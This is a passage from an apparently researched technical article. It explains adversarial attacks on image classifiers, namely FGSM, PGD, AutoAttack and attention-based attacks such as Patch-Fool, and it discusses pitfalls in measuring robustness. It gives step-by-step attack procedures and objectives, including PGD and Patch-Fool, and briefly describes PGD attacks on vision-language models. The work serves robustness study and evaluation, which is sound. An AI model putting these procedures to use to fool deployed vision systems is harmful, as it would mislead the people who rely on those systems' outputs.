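# Attention-based adversarial attacks on vision models, and how they differ from pixel-noise attacks

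## Adversarial images and the meanings of attention in vision models

A vision model is a program that computes something about an image's content, such as the name of the main object in a photo. An adversarial attack deliberately changes the image to make the model give a wrong answer. In the best-known kind, the pixel-noise attack, the attacker uses the model's gradients to find a faint pattern of noise that, spread over the whole image, pushes the output towards an error. Attention-based attacks also target a quantity, inside the model or derived from it, that describes how much each part of the image counts towards the result. Researchers call this quantity attention, but they use the word for at least two different things, and an attack on one is not necessarily an attack on the other.

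### What a classifier outputs and what an attacker changes

An image classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), or 150,528 in all. The classifier outputs one score per class, which means 1,000 scores for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photos that researchers often use for these tests. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, which are positive and sum to one, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to lower a loss, which is large when the correct class gets a low probability. An attacker keeps those internal numbers fixed and changes the image, usually to raise the same loss.

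An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Chen, He and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet*, write the task as a search for a change $\Delta x$ to the image $x$ such that

$$f(x+\Delta x) \neq f(x), \qquad \|\Delta x\| \leq \varepsilon$$

Here $f$ gives the predicted class, the double bars measure the size of the change, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on that size. In their example, an altered photo of a salamander looks almost the same as the original to a person, but several well-trained networks stop classifying it as a salamander. The formula compares the new prediction with the old one. If the old prediction was already wrong, changing it proves little, so a tester has to compare predictions with the true label.

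An objective and a budget define an attack. The objective is the quantity the attacker maximises or minimises, such as the loss or the attention paid to one region. The budget is the limit on how much of the image may change, and by how much. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, list budgets that limit the size of the whole change and others that confine it to a shape, such as a square patch or a frame around the edge. Inside a patch the attacker can often set the pixels to any value, so an adversarial example can be plainly visible.

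Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they have the target model's weights and gradients. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) specify in *Give Me Your Attention* that this access includes the outputs of intermediate layers, which an attacker needs to target anything inside the model. Without this access, an attacker can send the model many altered images and estimate the gradients from its outputs, though Chen and colleagues point out that the model's owner can easily detect so many queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead computes the adversarial image on a surrogate model they control, then uses it on the target. If a transfer attack targets attention, it targets the surrogate's attention.

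Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly before any attack, so its clean accuracy is 80%. If an attack on those 80 images causes the model to misclassify 50 of them, it still gets 30 of the 100 right, and its robust accuracy is 30%. The attack's success rate on correctly classified images is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, rather than the 70% found by subtracting 30 from 100. It's easy to mix up the two denominators when comparing papers. The 30% also applies only to one attack and one budget. A better attack within the same budget might leave only ten images correctly classified, so any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the real one.

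### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network passes small filters over an image. Each filter is a grid of learned numbers, often 3×3. At each position, the network multiplies the values under the filter by those numbers and adds the results. This produces a feature map, a new grid with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to these feature maps, so a deep layer can respond to a dog's ear, while the first layer responds only to edges. ResNets, a widely used family of convolutional networks, also add each block's input to its output through a residual, or skip, connection. The last layers turn the feature maps into class scores. A standard convolutional network has no self-attention, and because each filter covers a small neighbourhood, the network usually combines information from opposite corners of the image only after many layers.

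### A vision transformer, step by step

The transformer was originally designed for machine translation. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible and called the result the Vision Transformer, or ViT.

The model first cuts the image into square patches. With 16×16-pixel patches, a 224×224 image gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches, each covering about 0.5% of the picture. A patch holds 16×16×3 = 768 numbers. The model multiplies this list by a learned matrix to produce a vector, which is the patch's token. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the three models in the paper, a token also has 768 entries.

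The model then puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the list, bringing the total to 197 tokens. The class token doesn't correspond to any part of the image, and it starts with the same value for every image. It gathers information from the patches as it passes through the layers, and the model then computes the class scores from it alone. The model also adds a learned position vector to each token, because it has no other record of where each patch came from.

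Self-attention is the step where tokens exchange information. The model multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query and the key serve for matching, and the value carries the content that the token passes on. To update token $i$, the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token $j$ and divides by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of these vectors:

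$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

These are the attention scores. A softmax over $j$ turns them into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one for each query. The output for token $i$ is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, the whole step is the formula that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced:

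$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The softmax turns a query's scores into weights that sum to 1. If the scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the third score rises from 0 to 4, the weights become about 0.11, 0.04 and 0.84. The first two tokens lose most of their weight even though their scores haven't changed. Anyone who can raise one token's score therefore reduces the weight of all the others.

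Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing too large. Vaswani and colleagues note that if the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$. They suspected that large dot products push the softmax into a region where its gradients are extremely small. They scaled the scores to help training, but small gradients also hinder an attacker who follows gradients.

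Each transformer layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. ViT-Base has 12 heads per layer, with $d=64$. The model joins their outputs, mixes them with another learned matrix and adds the result to the tokens through a residual connection. A small network then processes each token separately, again with a residual connection. ViT-Base has 12 such layers. Each head has its own 197×197 table of attention weights, so one image produces 144 tables containing about 5.6 million weights.

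Information can travel farther in a single layer than in a convolutional network, because every token can draw on every other token from the first layer on. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far attention reaches in the trained model. They found that some heads in the lowest layers already spread their weight over most of the image, while others concentrate it near the query's own patch.

A model's weights are ordinarily the learned numbers that stay fixed after training, whereas attention weights are computed anew for each image. The softmax converts attention scores into attention weights. Lovisotto and colleagues distinguish scores from weights because their attack depends on the difference, but many other authors don't.

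### Two things called an attention map

An attention map in the first sense is a picture of attention weights. To draw one, a researcher picks a head and a layer, takes the class token's row from the table, drops the class token's own entry, and arranges the remaining 196 weights in a 14×14 grid. Enlarged to the size of the photo, the grid shows which patches the class token took content from in that head and layer. Each head in each layer has its own map. Croce and Hein, for example, show six for the last layer of DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, with one map per head. The weights in these maps are part of the model's computation. If an attacker changes a weight, the model mixes the values differently, and every later layer receives different input.

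An attention map in the second sense is a relevance heat map, which shows how much each pixel or region contributed to a prediction. It is computed afterward, and the model doesn't use it to make the prediction. Computing it doesn't require self-attention, so relevance heat maps exist for convolutional networks too.

Grad-CAM is one widely used method. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from a class $c$ that the user chooses and its score $y^c$ before the softmax. They take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer and calculate how strongly the score would react to a change at each position of each map. Averaging these gradients over the $Z$ positions of a map gives one importance number per map, and the heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps with negative values set to zero:

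$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The zeroing removes regions that count against the class. The result is coarse because it has the same resolution as the last feature maps, which is 14×14 for VGG, an older convolutional network.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, described by Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, distributes a model's output score all the way back to the pixels. Starting at the output, each neuron divides its share of the score, called its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to it, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. For example, if a neuron has relevance 6 and two inputs that contributed 3 and −1 to its sum of 2, the first input gets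 9 and the second gets −3, which still add up to 6. At the pixels, positive values are evidence for the class and negative values are evidence against it. Bach and colleagues define the method as a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm, and its different versions can give different maps for the same prediction.

Neither method can be applied to a transformer without choosing how to adapt it. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, had no convolutional layer for Grad-CAM, so they used the class token's entries in the last attention layer instead. They also built their own relevance method for transformers. It multiplies the relevance of each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, keeps the positive part, averages over heads and combines the layers. Although this method uses attention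 weights, its output is still a relevance heat map, because it depends on the class and the model never computes with it.

A paper's title doesn't establish which sense of "attention" the paper uses. Chen and colleagues' method, Attack on Attention, targets a relevance heat map for convolutional networks, produced by a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation that contrasts one class with the rest. Lovisotto and colleagues use "misdirecting attention" to mean changing the transformer's attention weights.

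### Where attention rollout falls

Attention rollout sits between the two. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed it for text models in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, because after a few layers a token no longer represents only its own word or patch. A high weight on the token for patch 7 in layer 10 may be a weight on content that the token picked up from patch 90 in an earlier layer.

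Rollout tries to trace the content back. For each layer it averages the attention weights over the heads, giving a matrix $W$, and mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to stand for the residual connection, since each token also keeps its old content:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

It then multiplies these matrices from the last layer down to the first. The class token's row in the product gives one number per patch (*Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, 2026). That paper and some others use $W+I$ without halving it, which doubles every layer's matrix and so only rescales the final map.

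For example, in the first layer of a toy model with two layers, patch 1 puts all its weight on patch 2, and the class token puts all its weight on itself. In the second layer, the class token puts all its weight on patch 1. The raw map from the second layer therefore assigns all the weight to patch 1, while rollout assigns 0.25 to each patch and 0.5 to the class token.

So rollout is computed afterwards, like a relevance heat map, but from attention weights alone. It uses no gradient or class score, and it works only for models that have attention weights. Rollout can't change unless those weights do, so for the purposes of an attack it belongs with them. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) similarly treats rollout as a closer readout of the transformer's own routing than gradient-based maps. Rollout is still an approximation. Abnar and Zuidema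 warn about their simplifying assumptions, chiefly that content combines linearly from layer to layer, and *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) notes that rollout describes propagation through attention, not exactly what happens to the tokens. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) says that rollout ignores skip connections and non-linear steps. The second criticism is fair, but the first can't be right for the original method, which includes the identity matrix to represent skip connections.

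The attention images in the ViT paper by Dosovitskiy and colleagues are rollout maps, not the weights of any one layer.

### One image, two maps

Selvaraju and colleagues compute Grad-CAM heat maps for a photo of a cat and a dog. The heat map for the class "tiger cat" covers the cat, and the one for "boxer" covers the dog. The researchers change only the class they choose, using the same image and network both times.

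A vision transformer given that photo computes one set of attention weights on the way to all 1,000 scores. A map of the class token's weights, or a rollout map, is therefore identical for "tiger cat" and "boxer", and it might well cover both animals. Chefer and colleagues show this on photos with two objects, where raw attention and rollout give the same map whichever object they select, while their own method gives a different map for each.

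Dependence on the class doesn't perfectly distinguish the maps. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from a chosen class, yet Chefer and colleagues found that its map on ViT hardly changed with the class. They masked pixels in order of relevance and measured the effect on the model's accuracy. The scores were nearly the same whether the map was for the predicted class or the true one. Removing the least relevant pixels first gave 43.49 for both, and removing the most relevant first gave 41.94 for the predicted class and 41.93 for the true class. These figures alone are weak evidence, because the predicted class is the true class for most images, and the two-object photos are more convincing.

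The maps can also move separately. Imagine a transformer with a single layer in which the class token puts 0.6 of its weight on the dog's patches and 0.4 on the cat's, while the values from the dog's patches add nothing to the "tiger cat" score. The attention map is brightest on the dog. The relevance map for "tiger cat" is dark there. Now suppose an attacker alters the cat's pixels so that the values change but the queries and keys don't. The relevance map changes and the attention weights stay exactly as they were. Chefer and colleagues make the general point when they object to reducing a head to its queries and keys, since the values and all the other layers take part in the prediction too. (How far either map explains a prediction is a separate question.)

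Attacking attention weights therefore differs from attacking a relevance heat map. To attack attention weights, the attacker needs a model with self-attention and must choose which layers, heads and tokens to target, but doesn't need to choose a class for that part of the objective. To attack a relevance heat map, the attacker must choose a class and a method for computing the map, and the model can also be a convolutional network. Chen and colleagues add that, in practice, it must be possible to calculate the gradient of the heat map itself with respect to the image, because the attacker uses that gradient to change the image.

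Some papers use "attention" for a third thing, the attacker's own weighting of image regions. This weighting is a mask that determines where the image is changed, or how strongly in each place. The mask may come from a map of the model, which makes this sense easy to confuse with the others. Lovisotto and colleagues mention methods that place a patch according to token saliency or how much attention a region draws in the clean image. Such methods use attention to choose the location, but their objective can still be the ordinary output loss. In that case the attack is not attention-based in the sense used here, which requires the objective to include a term for self-attention or for a relevance heat map.

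## Setting the budget and running the pixel-noise baseline

A comparison of an attention-based attack with pixel noise should first state each attack's objective, budget and access, meaning what the attacker can see of the model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends a similar statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, where knowledge corresponds to access and capabilities to the budget. A goal is the outcome that counts as success, usually any wrong class, and different objectives can serve the same goal. The tester sets the budget and access because they describe the conditions the model has to withstand, but the attacker is free to choose the objective. A model that withstands one objective can therefore still fail under another within the same budget.

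### Eight attacks on three axes

The table below starts with three pixel-noise attacks (FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack) and a plain patch attack, which rewrites a small region and uses only the output loss. The other four are attention-based. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) rewrites one or a few patches and is also designed to draw the model's attention to them. Attention-Fool is by Lovisotto and colleagues, and Attack on Attention is by Chen and colleagues. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) targets object detectors, which output boxes and labels instead of a single class. It scrambles attention in the detector's encoder, which relates image regions to one another before the model predicts any boxes.

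| Attack | Objective | Budget | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Output loss | Every value may change by up to ε | White-box, one gradient |
| PGD | Output loss | Same as FGSM | White-box, one gradient per step |
| AutoAttack | Two output losses, the smallest change that alters the class, and a random search | Same as FGSM | White-box for three parts, output scores only for the fourth |
| Plain patch attack | Output loss | One region, any pixel values | White-box |
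| Patch-Fool | Output loss plus the attention weights that the patch receives | One to four 16×16 patches, any pixel values | White-box, including attention weights |
| Attention-Fool | Attention scores that the patch's token receives | One patch, any pixel values | White-box, including attention scores |
| Attack on Attention | Relevance heat map for a class | Small change over the whole image | White-box on a surrogate, then transfer |
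| Encoder-attention attack (2026) | Distance between attention scores and a scrambled target, with no output loss | Every value may change by up to 8/255 | White-box, including attention scores |

PGD and Patch-Fool differ in both objective and budget. PGD raises the output loss and may alter every pixel slightly, while Patch-Fool adds an attention term to that loss and may alter one patch without limit. If Patch-Fool causes more errors, either difference could be responsible. A plain patch attack separates them because it has the same objective as PGD and the same budget as Patch-Fool.

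Fu and colleagues ran such an attack as a side experiment, placing the patch at random and using only the output loss. DeiT-S kept 7.41% accuracy and ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, kept 31.57%. Under PGD noise with ε = 0.001, DeiT-S did better, with 53.70% against 35.00% for ResNet-50. The transformer therefore lost its lead without any attention term in the loss, probably because the budget changed. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the patch attack ran for 250 steps and PGD for 20.

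The complementary test keeps the budget and changes the objective. Jayasundara and colleagues compare their attack with the strongest earlier one at the same limit per value and the same number of steps, so the size of the noise can't explain a difference in results. A complete comparison tests noise and patch attacks, each with and without the attention term, and gives all four the same search effort. Effort has to be matched separately because FGSM and PGD, for example, have the same objective and budget and differ only in how long they search.

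### Measuring noise and patches

Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so one grey level in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004. Budgets for pixel noise mostly limit either the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute change to any single value, or the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Suppose an attacker changes each of the 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image by 4/255. The ℓ∞ size is 4/255, and the ℓ2 length is

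$$\sqrt{150{,}528}\times\frac{4}{255}\approx 388\times 0.0157\approx 6.1$$

Now suppose the attacker changes only one 16×16 patch, but by 0.5 per value. The patch covers 0.51% of the image and holds 768 values, so the ℓ2 length is

$$\sqrt{768}\times 0.5\approx 27.7\times 0.5\approx 13.9$$

| Measure | Noise of 4/255 everywhere | One patch changed by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Values changed | 150,528 | 768 |
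| Largest change (ℓ∞) | 0.016 | 0.5 |
| Sum of all changes (ℓ1) | 2,361 | 384 |
| ℓ2 length | 6.1 | 13.9 |

The noise is about six times as large as the patch by the sum of changes, but the patch is more than twice as large by ℓ2 length and 32 times as large by ℓ∞. There's no neutral way to equate the two. Cutting the patch's change to 0.22 per value would match them on ℓ2 length, but that is still 14 times the noise's per-value limit. A result that holds for every change of up to 4/255 per value therefore doesn't cover the patch.

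The same number also means different things under different measures. An ℓ2 limit of 3, which some ImageNet tests use, allows a change of about 2/255 per value if the attacker spreads it evenly, or 28/255 (0.11) if the attacker puts all of it into one patch. An ℓ∞ limit never allows the attacker to concentrate the change this way. A reader has to check the measure, the image size and the pixel scale before comparing two reported values of ε.

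### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, makes a single step. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced it with this formula, where $L$ is the loss for the correct class $y$:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

The gradient has one entry per pixel value, and the sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1. Each pixel value then moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss is linear near the image, this is the best possible step when no value may change by more than ε. The loss then increases by the sum of each gradient entry times the change in its pixel value, and this sum is largest when every change has size ε and the same sign as its gradient entry.

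If all $N$ gradient entries have the same size $g$, noise whose signs match the gradient's raises the loss by $\varepsilon g N$. Noise of the same strength with random signs mostly cancels out, and its typical effect is only $\varepsilon g\sqrt{N}$. For 150,528 values, the aligned noise is about 388 times as effective. A network can therefore tolerate random noise well and still fail under gradient-aligned noise of the same size.

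Real losses curve, so the gradient at the original image can be a poor guide to the loss some distance away. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. Each step has the form

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

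where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves the result back into the budget. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Add random noise within the budget to the original image.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip every value to within ε of its original, and to the valid range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of steps, then start again from new random noise if the prediction is still correct.

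For example, with a budget of four grey levels, a value that starts at 100 can move anywhere from 96 to 104. If it is at 103 and the next step adds two levels, it would reach 105, so clipping brings it back to 104. PGD-20 means PGD with 20 steps.

The step size and the number of steps have to fit the budget. Jayasundara and colleagues use ten steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255, which is enough for a pixel value to cross the whole allowed range with a little to spare. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) uses ten steps of one tenth of the budget (ε/10). A value that starts at its original level then reaches the edge of the budget only if all ten steps go the same way, which leaves almost no room to correct a wrong step.

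To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts for each of several images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photos in ten classes). The runs produced different altered images with very similar final losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Later tests supported this for many models but found serious exceptions.

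### What AutoAttack adds

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many of PGD's failures to two ordinary choices, a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

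where $z_i$ is the score for class $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. When a model is almost certain, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so all the terms nearly vanish. The computer may then round the gradient to exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. A model's owner can cause this without making the model any safer. Multiplying all the class scores by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the probabilities extreme.

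Croce and Hein replace cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{r - z_y}{s_1 - s_3}$$

Here $r$ is the highest score of any wrong class, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. The numerator stays negative until a wrong class overtakes the correct one, so the attacker tries to raise the ratio. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 scales the numerator and the denominator equally, so the ratio stays the same.

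Their version of PGD, Auto-PGD, also adjusts the step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them at set checkpoints if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the objective, or if the best result has stopped improving. After each halving, it continues from the best image found. The new loss mattered more than the new step rule in their tests. With cross-entropy, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the version of ordinary PGD that succeeded most often and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. Switching Auto-PGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average to 48.53%, with the same budget and access.

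AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one with cross-entropy loss and the other with a DLR loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and uses only the model's output scores. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

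Counting an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it can give a lower accuracy than the best single attack. One CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 79.28%. The first two attacks reduced it to 39.99% and 32.34%, FAB did not reduce it at all, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. The combination reduced it to 18.50%, because different attacks succeeded on different images. The model's creators had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack.

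Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published models without randomness in their predictions. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but one, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The models came from papers at leading conferences, so publication doesn't guarantee a sound baseline. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, but it covers noise budgets, and none of its four parts includes an attention term or a patch.

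### Signs of a weak baseline

A baseline is too weak if more steps or restarts would still lower the model's accuracy. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends doubling the number of steps to check that the attack doesn't succeed more often, and confirming that many steps beat one. An attack without restarts can pass these checks and still be too weak. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), increasing the attack to 100 steps without restarts lowered a CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator then used 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and got 52.9%. That figure comes from a subset of 1,000 images, so its standard error is about 1.6 points, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

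Repeating the same attack also has limits. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) reports a test with 50-step PGD and 1,000 restarts in which robust accuracy levelled off above the value from AutoAttack. Adding a different kind of attack can therefore lower measured robust accuracy more than further PGD restarts.

Plotting accuracy against budget is another good check on the attack. When ε reaches 0.5, the attacker can set every pixel value to 0.5, turning any photo into the same grey square. The classifier gives one answer for that square, which is right for only 0.1% of images if there are 1,000 equally common classes. If accuracy stays far above chance at such a budget, the attack has failed.

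Running several attacks at a small budget can also show which ones are weak. Fu and colleagues tested CW, an older attack that optimises a different loss, under the same ℓ∞ limits as PGD-20. At ε = 0.003, DeiT-S kept 44.22% accuracy under CW and 11.40% under PGD-20. At ε = 0.005, it kept 34.65% and 2.91%. Testing with CW alone would have overstated the model's robust accuracy by more than 30 points at either budget.

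*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD attacks on the image input of two vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The accuracy of one, Llama 3.2 Vision, fell by roughly 10 percentage points and then changed little as the noise grew. The paper tentatively links this plateau to the model's architecture and training. A stalled attack would produce the same curve, so restarts and an attack without gradients would help check for this. Vision-language models may also answer some questions correctly without using the picture, which would keep their accuracy well above zero under any image attack.

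Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients exist but don't point towards errors. One sign is that an attack without gradients does better than an attack with them, as Square Attack did on the CIFAR-10 model above. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of nine published defences from one 2018 conference relied on gradient masking. *In Transformer We Trust?* describes a version in transformers, where numbers inside the attention blocks can become so small after adversarial training that the computer rounds them to zero, which hides the gradient from an attacker.

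In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) examined defences that inject random noise into the network. They argue that the five standard signs of gradient masking miss some cases, so a defence that shows none of them may still be masking its gradients.

Random noise is an easy control to run. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests trying at least 10,000 random patterns per image, at the same size as the attack, and checking that they succeed less often. The same control makes sense for patches, because covering part of an object could cause errors by itself. *Vision Transformers* (2025), a study of realistic adversarial patches, leaves the comparison with random and harmless patches to future work. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell how many of the errors came from the optimised pattern.

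### Transformers against convolutional networks

In 2021 and 2022, several groups reported that vision transformers resist pixel noise better than convolutional networks. Fu and colleagues made one of the more complete comparisons, using official pretrained models on ImageNet. The table shows accuracy in percent for DeiT-S, ResNet-50 and Swin-T, a transformer that computes attention within local windows.

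| Model | Clean | PGD-20, ε = 0.001 | PGD-20, 0.003 | PGD-20, 0.005 | AutoAttack, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 79.53 | 53.70 | 11.40 | 2.91 | 51.88 | 7.70 |
| Swin-T | 80.96 | 38.80 | 2.72 | 1.08 | 35.81 | 2.04 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.15 | 35.00 | 1.42 | 0.18 | 25.42 | 1.23 |

Under PGD, DeiT-S is 18.7 points more accurate than ResNet-50 at the smallest budget. AutoAttack widens this gap to 26.5 points because PGD overestimated ResNet-50's accuracy more than DeiT-S's, so a weak baseline doesn't explain the lead at this budget. At a budget of 0.003, AutoAttack narrows the gap from 10.0 to 6.5 points. Swin-T's accuracy is much closer to ResNet-50's than to DeiT-S's, so not all transformers have the same advantage.

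The budgets are tiny. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level, so rounding would erase it if the attacker had to save the image as an 8-bit file. The large lead therefore applies to an attacker who can feed fractional pixel values directly into the model. At 0.005, slightly more than one grey level, both models have almost no accuracy left. A budget of 4/255 is about three times as large and includes every change allowed at 0.005, so neither model could do better at 4/255 under an equally effective attack.

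Aldahdooh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2021 with 1,000 images that all their models had classified correctly. Their PGD run was short, but they also used AutoAttack. Their plain transformers were pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, while the convolutional networks were not. This difference can't fully explain the result, since the hybrid transformers were trained only on standard ImageNet and still did better than the convolutional networks.

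The training recipe is another possible explanation. *In Transformer We Trust?*, a 2026 review, describes work by Bai and colleagues (2021) that compared DeiT-S and ResNet-50 under matched training. The convolutional network equalled or beat the transformer under strong gradient attacks such as PGD. Fu and colleagues found a large lead for the transformer with the same two architectures, using the official weights. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) also cites Bai and colleagues, along with a 2022 study by Mo and colleagues, for the view that transformers aren't inherently more robust. It also mentions a 2024 training method that put transformers ahead again. These results suggest that the ranking depends heavily on training.

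Both 2026 papers rely on older experiments for this comparison. *SORA* (2026) adds new measurements, but in a different setting, with a small vision transformer adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of medical images. Convolutional networks generally did better there, possibly because the transformer needs more data. None of the three papers repeats Fu and colleagues' comparison on newer ImageNet models, so it's unclear whether the 2022 ranking still holds.

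The *SORA* results also show how the choice of baseline attack affects the measured robustness of a modern transformer. On one of the three datasets, a model trained with two-step PGD had a clean accuracy of 45.70%. Its accuracy fell to 26.82% under FGSM, 26.52% under ten-step PGD and 22.21% under AutoAttack. The FGSM and PGD results were nearly identical, but both overstated the robust accuracy by more than four points.

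## Choosing a patch by attention: Patch-Fool

Pixel noise can make a vision transformer fail while barely changing its attention. Fu and colleagues plotted DeiT-S's attention weights for a photo with and without PGD-20 noise at ε = 0.003. The plots differed little in any layer, although noise of that size cuts the model's accuracy from 79.53% to 11.40%. They cover only one query token, so they illustrate the point but don't prove it.

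Fu and colleagues asked whether attention was really robust or whether earlier attacks had failed to exploit it. Some attacks on language models replace a word with a synonym, and vision transformers process image patches roughly as language models process words. They therefore designed Patch-Fool, an attack that rewrites a whole patch.

### From attention weights to pixels

The attacker has to choose a patch $p$ and a change $E$ to its pixels:

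$$\max_{p,\,E}\; J(X+\mathbb{1}_p\odot E,\; y)$$

Here $X$ is the image as a list of patches, $y$ is the correct class, and $J$ is the loss. The factor $\mathbb{1}_p$ is 1 for patch $p$ and 0 for all others, so only that patch changes. There is no limit on the size of $E$.

Optimising each of the 196 patches in turn would take 196 runs per image. Fu and colleagues instead choose the patch first, using the attention weights. For every token $j$ in layer $l$, they add up the weights that all queries $i$ in all heads $h$ give to it:

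$$s_j^{(l)}=\sum_{h,i} a_j^{(l,h,i)}$$

Each query's attention weights sum to one in each head. DeiT-S has six heads and 197 tokens, so the attention received in one layer totals 6×197 = 1,182, an average of 6 per token. A patch with a sum of 30 receives five times the average. The attacker picks the patch with the highest sum in layer 5, or the top few if the attack is allowed to change more than one.

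Fu and colleagues prefer an early layer because tokens in later layers also contain content from other patches. Within the first six layers of DeiT-B, the largest of the three DeiT models they tested, the choice makes little difference, with robust accuracy ranging from 21.03% for layer 5 to 23.96% for layer 2. They report 22.12% elsewhere in the paper for what seems to be the same layer-5 setting, so a difference of one point means little.

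The attacker then optimises the pixels. The objective adds the attention that the patch receives in every layer to the classification loss, which is cross-entropy:

$$J = J_{\mathrm{CE}}+\alpha\sum_{l} J_{\mathrm{ATTN}}^{(l)}, \qquad J_{\mathrm{ATTN}}^{(l)}=\sum_{h,i}a_p^{(l,h,i)}$$

Fu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.002. The whole attack on one image goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the image and sum the attention that each patch receives in layer 5.
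2. Select the patch with the highest sum.
3. Calculate the gradients of the classification loss and of each layer's attention term with respect to the patch's pixels.
4. Remove any part of the attention gradients that would lower the classification loss.
5. Change the pixels using Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each value, and return to step 3 until 250 steps are complete.

The attention term uses the weights after the softmax, where, as Lovisotto and colleagues object, the gradients are often very small.

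### When the two gradients conflict

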